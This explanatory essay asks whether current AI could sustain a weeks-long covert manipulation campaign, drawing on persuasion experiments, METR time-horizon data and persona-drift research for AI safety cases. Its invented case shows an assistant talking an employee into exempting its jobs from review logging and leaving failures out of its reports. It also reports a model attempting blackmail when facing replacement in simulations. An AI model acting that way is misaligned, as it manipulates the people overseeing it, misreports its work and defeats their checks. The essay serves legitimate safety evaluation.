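# Can current AI sustain a manipulation campaign for weeks? The argument from limits on long-run coherence

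## The argument that AI cannot keep up a manipulation campaign for weeks

AI safety researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues a goal contrary to what its developers or users want. Some of the harms they fear would require such a system to manipulate the same person for weeks, through many conversations, for a purpose the person never learns. The argument from limits on long-run coherence is that current systems would fail before they achieved that purpose, because they lose track of long tasks, drift from the character or goal they started with, and change approach for no reason. If that is right, these harms can be ruled out for now without proving that the system is well-behaved.

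### What a model keeps between conversations

Language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They are then trained further to act as assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks. A model works from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added.

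Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so when a conversation ends and a new one opens with a fresh window, the model retains nothing of the old one. An assistant can ask on Tuesday how Monday's meeting went only if other software saved a note about the meeting and put it back into the window. Such notes, summaries and records are called external memory. The software that saves and fetches them is part of the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, schedules and standing instructions. "The AI" that a person deals with for six weeks is therefore many separate runs of one model, which share only what the scaffold passes along.

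### Manipulation and the six-week case

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or actions that works by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use nearly the same definition. They distinguish manipulation, which gets around a person's capacity to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person to weigh them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. A system that used only true statements and fair arguments to pursue an undisclosed goal would be manipulative under this definition, but perhaps not under the first.

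A campaign is a series of contacts with one person, the target, over weeks. All the contacts serve one goal, which the target does not know. A contact is a single conversation or exchange of messages.

In an invented case, Ines works at a software company where an AI assistant runs data-processing jobs. Each job leaves a log that a review team reads. Ines controls the logging and can exempt jobs from it. Suppose training has left the assistant with an unintended goal of running jobs that no one reviews. If it asked her on the first day to stop logging its work, she would refuse.

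In the first week, the assistant clears a backlog that Ines had been dreading. In the second, it mentions, truthfully, that logging slows down the nightly jobs. In the third, it asks for a two-week exemption from logging, for test jobs only, and she agrees. A week later, it reports that the exemption saved eleven hours of machine time but omits that two of the exempt jobs failed in a way the logs would have caught. In week five, it asks her what the review team might object to and drafts some answers. In week six, it sends her a change request that makes the exemption permanent and extends it to every job. The request describes this as tidying up an existing arrangement, and Ines approves it.

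No single message here would alarm anyone, but each step depends on earlier ones. The report in week four has to agree with what the assistant told her in week two, and the final request looks like tidying up only to someone who said yes in week three. The case follows the pattern of a scenario in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant deployed for safety research earns credit through helpful work, presents its requests for wider access as necessary to that research, and tailors its appeals to each researcher's motives until someone gives it access to its own weights.

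### Safety cases, and why people are a way around them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. An inability argument is the part of a safety case that claims the system could not cause a particular harm even if it tried. Other parts may claim that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system would not try to cause it.

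*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of an inability argument. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways the system could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are easier than causing the harm, so that a system that fails them could not cause it. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them. The argument also requires that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use and that the red team was about as inventive as a real attacker would be. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an argument of this type for cyberattacks, dividing the main claim into narrower ones and supporting each with evidence.

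Even if a developer has shown that a model cannot break into the server that stores its weights, the model might still manipulate an employee who has access to the server. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore split the claim "the model will not copy its own weights to the outside" into two branches, one for technical attacks and one for manipulation, and ask for evidence on each. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) likewise lists targeted persuasion of powerful individuals among the abilities that a developer should examine before claiming that a model is incapable of harm.

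For the manipulation branch, Dassanayake and colleagues describe direct and indirect evidence. Direct evidence comes from tests in which the model tries to manipulate human participants in realistic settings and fails. They suggest, for example, requiring 99% confidence that it succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts on each task. Indirect evidence shows that the model lacks an ability every attack would need, and they name three: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. The argument from long-run coherence is indirect and concerns limits on strategic planning. Dassanayake and colleagues rate indirect arguments as generally weaker because they also assume that the list of required abilities covers every possible route.

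### Why the argument rests on duration

The evidence shows that models are persuasive enough to worry about, at least in text conversations with strangers, so the simpler argument that they lack the persuasive skill for manipulation fails there.

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 moved people's agreement by about 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.9 points for a written message from the same model. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

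Two 2026 papers compared AI with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of its two experiments, a chat with a model raised support for a college tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for cash prizes, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The paper also compared AI with professional canvassers raising real money for Save the Children. People who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, and people who talked with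 a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. When the experimenters limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human typing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell to zero. That matters for a case like Ines's. An assistant that buried her in claims about logging would be using a method that works in a nine-minute survey chat, but it would also make its interest in the subject rather obvious.

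These are mostly tests of argument, but Akbulut and colleagues come closer to testing manipulation. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal concerning the participant's views on policy, money or health, and in some conditions told it to use manipulative techniques. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, and the measure of success also counted honest persuasion, so the results do not isolate the effect of these techniques.

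None of these experiments had a model work on one person for weeks toward a hidden goal. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Anyone who claims that current AI can't run such a campaign has to show that it fails over weeks rather than within a single conversation.

### The argument in premises

No single source states the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows:

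1. Some severe harms that a misaligned AI could cause through people need a campaign; one conversation would not be enough.
2. A campaign needs a stable goal, persona, strategy and record of facts from one contact to the next.
3. Current models do not keep these stable over weeks.
4. Nothing else supplies them.

From these it follows that current models cannot cause the harms in premise 1.

The first two premises come mainly from Dassanayake and colleagues, who describe attacks that build up over many interactions and treat failure to maintain a strategy over extended interactions as evidence that a model cannot plan. The case of Ines shows why premise 2 includes each of its items. An assistant that lost its goal might recommend more logging in week four. One that changed from modest to pushy would make her suspicious. If it dropped the gradual approach and asked for everything in week three,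 she would refuse. If it forgot the reason it had given for the small exemption, she might well start asking questions.

Premise 3 comes from more scattered sources. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that models "probably lack the capability for sustained real-world manipulation campaigns", but they did not base this judgement on measurements of an actual campaign. Developers have also cited models' limits on long tasks as evidence of safety in related areas. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the first general claim in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. Another Anthropic risk report includes "limited capabilities in long-horizon software tasks" among its supporting claims. Both reports concern sabotage in general, so applying their claims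 to weeks of conversation with a person requires a further inference.

Almost nobody asserts premise 4 outright, but it appears as something developers must address. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, so the developer must either argue that better scaffolds would not make the model dangerous or monitor for them. Dassanayake and colleagues ask for a safety margin for the same reason. Testing only the bare model would leave this premise unsupported.

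### Whether the harm needs a campaign

Premise 1 can be tested without knowing anything about coherence. It is enough to ask whether a single conversation could do the same damage.

Sometimes it plainly could. Blackmail takes one message and one damaging fact. Dassanayake and colleagues note that the fact might come out slowly, through a relationship of trust, but also that a model could piece it together from public information. They recount tests in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. An attempt in a simulation is a long way from a success with a real employee, who can take the threat straight to the security team. Still, nothing in the attempt depends on remembering last month. A bribe is similar: one offer, to someone ambitious enough to take it. (Neither is manipulation in the narrow sense, since a person who gives in to a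 threat may be reasoning perfectly well. Dassanayake and colleagues use the word more broadly and include both, and a company would care about the outcome either way.)

A single lie may also be enough. If Ines approves thirty change requests a day and only glances at each, the assistant could skip the six-week campaign and label the dangerous request as routine maintenance.

An AI could also try plain argument. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it after one conversation, though no one in those experiments gave up more than part of a £1 bonus. If Ines's refusal were as easy to change as a survey answer, one afternoon of argument would succeed nearly half the time. Her refusal is surely firmer, because she is responsible for the logging system, can ask a colleague, and has a reason for her view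 that predates the conversation.

It is also unclear that time helps the manipulator as much as premise 1 suggests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most directly relevant experiment. The researchers built a chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, without arousing suspicion. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that a separate group had at the end. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the topic, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The stealth group was also slightly more likely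 to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it.

Taken at face value, this suggests that a manipulator should prefer one good conversation to two months of hints, but Velez and colleagues tested repetition more than planning. The instruction asked for passing mentions, at most one in a relevant session, rather than steps that built on one another as the assistant's steps with Ines do. The chatbot could also mention its subject only when it came up, which happened in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, whereas the assistant can raise logging at any time because it is part of Ines's job. The researchers also measured an opinion, while the harm in Ines's case is an act.

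Whether premise 1 holds probably depends on whether the manipulator needs a lasting change of opinion or a single act. An approval takes a second, and it doesn't matter if the person who gave it later has second thoughts. But some harms, such as the slow erosion of a company's safety culture that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, depend on people staying persuaded. Persuasion from one conversation fades, so someone would have to keep renewing it. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign also looks necessary when the target would refuse the direct request and has the time and colleagues to check a false one, as in the case of Ines.

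So premise 1 is true of some harms, which is all it claims, and the conclusion applies only to those. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that a model that understands other minds well but plans poorly might still manipulate people in short interactions. A safety case that relied on incoherence would need a separate answer to threats, bribes and well-placed lies. The employer could provide part of that answer by requiring a second signature from the review team for every change to the logging. A single careless approval by Ines would then no longer be enough, and the assistant would have to persuade two people.

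## What task-length measurements say about a campaign

Premise 3 is that current models do not keep their goal, persona, strategy and facts stable over weeks. This seems testable by timing, and METR has published measurements of roughly that kind since March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) also offered an explanation that fits the premise. AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step.

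By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR counts only the time a person would spend working, and during most of the six-week campaign against Ines nobody is doing any work on it. Its calendar length alone therefore doesn't show that it is well out of reach.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To measure task length, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in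 successful attempts, so if one expert needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

A model then attempts the same tasks through a scaffold, usually six to eight times each. Software scores each attempt as pass or fail, and human reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Before the November 2026 update, METR had about 230 tasks. The shortest took a person about a second, and none took more than 30 hours.

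The last step is to fit a curve. Models pass fewer tasks as the tasks get longer, and METR assumes that the pass rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of human time. On that scale, the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as big as the step from 10 to 20 hours. In the equation that METR uses, rearranged slightly, the chance p of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

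METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The first is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The second sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the METR results that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures are from August 2025, and METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so they serve here only to show the arithmetic. For p = 0.8, the term 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β) and β is about 0.81. For p = 0.9, the same term is one ninth, so a model that has an even chance on a task of over two hours is 90% reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes or less.

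The formula also gives horizons for lower success rates, which matter more for an inability argument. GPT-5's 10% horizon comes out at about 34 hours. A model usually fails tasks well beyond its 50% horizon but sometimes completes them, far more often than the one time in a thousand that Dassanayake and colleagues would allow.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If campaigns behaved the same way, some would work every time and others would fail every time, and a developer could not tell from the average which were which.

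### The figures for late 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months for most of the period since 2019. The pace has picked up recently. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains.

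METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main numbers from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, may go further. METR (2026) tested it before its release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model.

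Estimates of horizons this long have wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there is little data on where a model starts to fail when it passes most of the longest tasks. In May METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates. Timing several experts on a task of a week or more is slow and expensive. Because the suite relies on estimates instead, "about a work week" is a rough figure.

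### Fourteen hours over six weeks

METR measures a task's length by the hours a person would spend working on it, excluding nights, weekends and time spent waiting for a reply. The model's running time isn't counted either, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Suppose a human manipulator had the assistant's place at Ines's company and spent twenty minutes a day reading what she had written, deciding what to say next and writing it. Over 42 days, or 1,008 hours of calendar time, that comes to 14 hours of work. Even this may be an overestimate, because most of the assistant's work is its ordinary job and only a handful of messages serve the hidden goal. Someone who handled only those messages might finish in an afternoon.

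In 2025 it hardly mattered whether one counted the campaign as 14 hours or six weeks, because both were far longer than the tens of minutes in Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. With a horizon of about 40 hours, the campaign fits within the horizon if it counts as 14 hours but not if it counts as six weeks.

METR's equation gives GPT-5 about a 19% chance of completing a 14-hour task. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same β would have about a 70% chance, though this figure is only an illustration because the β comes from an older model. Opus 4.6 had a flatter curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, and a slope like that would lower the figure to about 65%. With either slope, the measurement no longer supports premise 3 if a campaign is treated as a software task of the same length.

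There are reasons not to be so willing, and some come from how long the campaign lasts. In METR's tests an agent works through a task in one attempt, and little in its surroundings changes unless the agent changes it. Ines goes home 41 times before the campaign ends, and much can change without the assistant's involvement. She might mention the exemption to a colleague at lunch, or the review team might rewrite its rules in week four. The assistant also starts each contact with a fresh context window. Its developer might replace the model with a newer version halfway through, and the new one would have to continue a scheme it had never seen. Simulations such as Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a small business through months of simulated time, come closer to these conditions than METR's tasks do.

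So calendar time makes a campaign harder in ways that the 14 hours leave out, but the number of weeks doesn't measure the added difficulty. A campaign with one contact a month for a year would take four hours of work and have only eleven gaps, so it could well be easier than the six weeks with Ines.

### One long task or many short ones

Counting the contacts as 14 hours of work also assumes that they form a single task. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Searching a very long text for specific details fails the test for the same reason. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has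 already been tried.

The campaign against Ines looks much like debugging. Six people could not each take one of the six weeks and all start on Monday, because the person with week six would not know whether Ines had agreed to the two-week exemption in week three. If she had refused, everything after that would have needed rethinking. By METR's test, the campaign is therefore one 14-hour task.

But the rule depends on whether people could do the pieces in parallel, and different people can also carry out a campaign in turn. Call centres work this way. When a customer rings back, someone new reads the file and carries on. The file on Ines would be short, with the complaint about slow nightly jobs, the dates of the exemption, the eleven hours saved and the two failures that the assistant left out of its report. With that file and an instruction for the day, writing the next message is a twenty-minute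 job. On the same borrowed curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 98% of software tasks of that length, though small failure rates do add up over 42 contacts. Somebody would still have to write the instruction for the day. If the plan is a single document that the assistant drafts in the first week and seldom changes, drafting it is one more task of an hour or two.

The same trick would also shorten some of METR's long tasks. A programmer who hands over a half-fixed system writes down what has been tried, yet METR still counts debugging as long work. Debugging presumably takes long because it is hard to write good notes before knowing which details will matter. With Ines, an assistant would surely record that she approved the exemption. It might not record that she joked about the review team, though that joke could be the best clue to what would persuade her in week five.

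There is some evidence that agents can complete projects far longer than their measured horizons when the work divides well. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a giant game to a new platform, jobs that would each take a person many weeks or months. The agents did these jobs imperfectly, but better than a naive reading of their horizons would have suggested. The jobs were also very well specified. An agent that loses track while writing a compiler can run test programs to see what works. The assistant has no such test for Ines's reactions. If the week-two remark about slow jobs made her slightly wary, the assistant may not find out until she turns down the request in week six.

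A campaign that proceeds by small requests seems more like a relay of short tasks, because the assistant can tell roughly where it stands from each yes or no, and the record fits on a page. One that depends on a deepening friendship, where the useful knowledge is mostly tone and shared history, is closer to METR's single long task. Anyone who relies on the full 14 hours to argue that AI can't sustain a campaign would therefore have to show that the assistant couldn't break the work into shorter tasks, which depends on scaffolds and notes as much as on the model.

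### How far to trust the curve

Critics have examined METR's statistics closely, and much of the criticism comes from METR itself. In its own analysis of the method, METR found that the choice of tasks is the largest source of error. There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result substantially. For instance, excluding METR's public tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems.

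Failures on easy tasks also distort the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by flattening, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

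The human times used to measure task length are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single expert attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks over eight hours in the January 2026 version had measured times. METR expects that the lengths of the longest tasks are mostly overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

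*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between experts would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

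Dividing a 40-hour horizon by 2.3 leaves a little over 17 hours, still longer than the campaign's 14. Several errors in the same direction could eliminate that difference, but anyone defending premise 3 would have to assume those errors, and assume new ones as the horizon grew.

Another complaint is that METR treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Fithian found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a tenfold increase. If contacts behave like software tasks, a model that can manage a three-minute exchange with Ines can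 probably manage a half-hour one, but keeping a single piece of work together for 14 hours is much harder. This makes it more important whether the campaign is a relay of separate contacts or one long task.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the complaint to every measure of AI capability, arguing that none has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. This is a serious problem for judging whether progress is exponential. It matters less for premise 3, which depends only on whether AI can do a particular kind of work.

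### From software to people

How well a software horizon predicts success with people is much more uncertain than anything in the curve. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 40-hour software horizon could have a horizon for influence of 24 minutes, two orders of magnitude lower, or 400 hours, one order higher, without contradicting anything METR has measured.

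Two companies have published data on their own staff's work that suggest how much worse models do in messier settings. As Faisal notes, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, measures the gap at 80% reliability using data from OpenAI and Google. He puts the real-work horizon at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, not from METR's own measurements. He responds to critics who think the index is a poor choice or who suspect that some tasks in the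 companies' data were impossible for anyone. Impossible tasks would sharply lower an 80% horizon, but it would take a lot of them to explain a factor of 33. On a curve with GPT-5's β, 80% reliability at 16 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half and a roughly 14% chance of success on a 14-hour task. Premise 3 looks much stronger if a campaign resembles this work more than it resembles METR's tests.

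Epoch AI, a research group, set a stricter test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, which gave six models 11 realistic tasks taken from the group's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standard it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

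A manipulator also has to gather context, so these results are some evidence about a campaign. But Epoch AI asked for work as good as its own staff's, while a message to Ines only has to satisfy Ines, who is busy, already finds the assistant useful, and isn't grading what it writes.

Models show a similar weakness on METR's new judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance is rising here too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below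 it. There are only a few of these tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

In both designing an evaluation and manipulating a colleague, the result of a decision can take weeks to appear. One such decision is whether to ask for the exemption in week three or wait until week five. But a careful manipulator can get quicker feedback by running a test at little risk, which a researcher choosing a direction for the next year cannot do. The small request in week three is both a step in the campaign and a test, because her answer shows the assistant how she feels about logging at a point when a refusal would barely set it back.

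Slow feedback also affects how fast models are likely to improve. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can recognise success at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found its clearest evidence of acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up in the same way. A developer could score a nine-minute persuasive conversation with a survey question at the end, thousands of times a day, but scoring a six-week campaign takes six weeks. Models will therefore probably become good at single conversations well before they become good at campaigns, and the experiments in which they out-argued champion debaters are at least consistent with that. We can't assume that METR's doubling time of 3.6 months applies to campaigns.

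METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI all tested technical, research or office work, so none of their figures is a time horizon for social influence. To produce one by METR's method, researchers would choose an act, such as getting a volunteer to drop a safety check, and time skilled people trying to bring it about. Models would then attempt the same thing with other volunteers, and the researchers would fit a curve relating the models' success rate to the time people needed.

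Timing would be the first problem, because METR bases a task's length on how long successful people take, and even professional persuaders mostly fail. If one fundraiser in ten talked a stranger into a large donation in twenty minutes, METR's method would label this a twenty-minute task, though the other nine failed. More hours might not help those nine, just as more openings did not help the chatbot in the stealth experiment of Velez and colleagues. An extra hour usually brings a competent programmer closer to finishing a software task, but the outcome with Ines may depend mostly on whether she is the kind of person who would ever exempt a job from logging. If she isn't, the assistant could spend 14 hours or 400 on her with the same result.

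A time horizon also wouldn't capture a change in tone, which Ines would notice at once. METR scores whether the finished program works, so an agent that was courteous in the first hour and curt by the tenth would still pass.

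## Whether a model keeps the same persona and the same goal

A model can lose its persona but keep its goal, or the reverse. For example, an assistant may still be polite two weeks after dropping its goal. Premise 3 covers both failures, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Studies of "drift" measure at least three different things.

Suppose Ines's company calls its assistant Otto and tells it to be dry, brief and modest. Otto is an assigned persona, a character that exists only because the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the top of the context window) describes it. The model also has a default character, the helpful assistant its makers trained it to be, which it uses when no other persona is assigned. The goal is separate from the persona, since a chatty Otto could work towards unlogged jobs just as a dry one could. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey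 of research on AI agents that do long tasks, likewise separates goal drift from loss of accuracy, because an agent's objective can shift without its actions becoming less competent.

### Why an instruction might fade

The usual explanation of drift comes from research on chatbots that are now very old. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one that told the chatbot always to reply in French. To test whether a chatbot still obeyed its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what a tourist should do in London. A short program then scored the answer, in the French case by the probability that it was in French. In 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, obedience fell markedly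 within eight rounds. The chatbot also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's replies.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model divides a fixed total of attention across everything in its window, so a short system prompt can lose its share as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues measured that share in a smaller model and found that it stayed almost level while the model wrote its reply, then dropped sharply when the next turn began. Dilution alone would have produced a smooth decline whoever was speaking. In their mathematical account, which holds for a simplified model, the model's own words stay within a narrow range of internal directions, and someone else's words widen that range. They called the effect attention decay and offered it as a hypothesis for why models stop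 following the system prompt, since they had shown only that attention and obedience fall together.

Later experiments support this idea for some assigned characters, but much less for the default character or for goals. If it held in all these cases, it would fit premise 3 well, because each message from Ines would weaken the effect of Otto's instructions a little more, and six weeks of messages would weaken it a lot.

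### Assigned characters

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The dialogues lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each cut, so they could compare a model's answers before any conversation with its answers after a short one and a long one.

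As the dialogues went on, the models kept to their characters less well. Scores from a judge model, a language model that rates other models' answers, fell for the characters' knowledge, their style and staying in role. The persona weakened faster when the user wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon, than when the conversation was about the character. On a personality questionnaire, the answers moved away from those of the character and towards those of the same model with no persona. The instructions were still in the context window throughout, since the longest dialogue took up 110,000 of its 262,000 tokens.

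Newer models also drift from an assigned persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms in those turns on a clinical questionnaire for observers, scored from 0 to 54. When nobody intervened, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the symptoms had disappeared by the end of the conversation.

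That is a steep fall, but a distractible student is very different from a trained assistant. Leins and colleagues left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. A manipulator who has the model play a dry, modest office assistant is using a persona close to the model's default.

A third way to measure a persona does without judges. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated clients about their worries, feelings and motives before a conversation and again during it. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and calculated

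drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E₀, Eₜ)

where E₀ is the embedding of the first answer and Eₜ that of the later one. The score is 0 if the two point the same way and grows as they diverge. It is cheap and consistent, but it records any change at all. A client whose adviser has just settled a worry about a pension ought to describe that worry differently, and the formula counts this as drift.

### The default character

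*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from the default character in three open models, using their activations, the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. The researchers recorded the average activations while a model played each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again while it answered as itself. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how much the model is acting as its usual self.

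They then had other AI systems play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The models stayed close to their default during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Replies further from the default along the axis were more often harmful. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

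The pattern doesn't look like a slow leak. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. A model that has wandered off during a confession would presumably come most of the way back if the next message asked about a spreadsheet. (The latest message does depend on the conversation before it, so the two influences aren't fully separate.)

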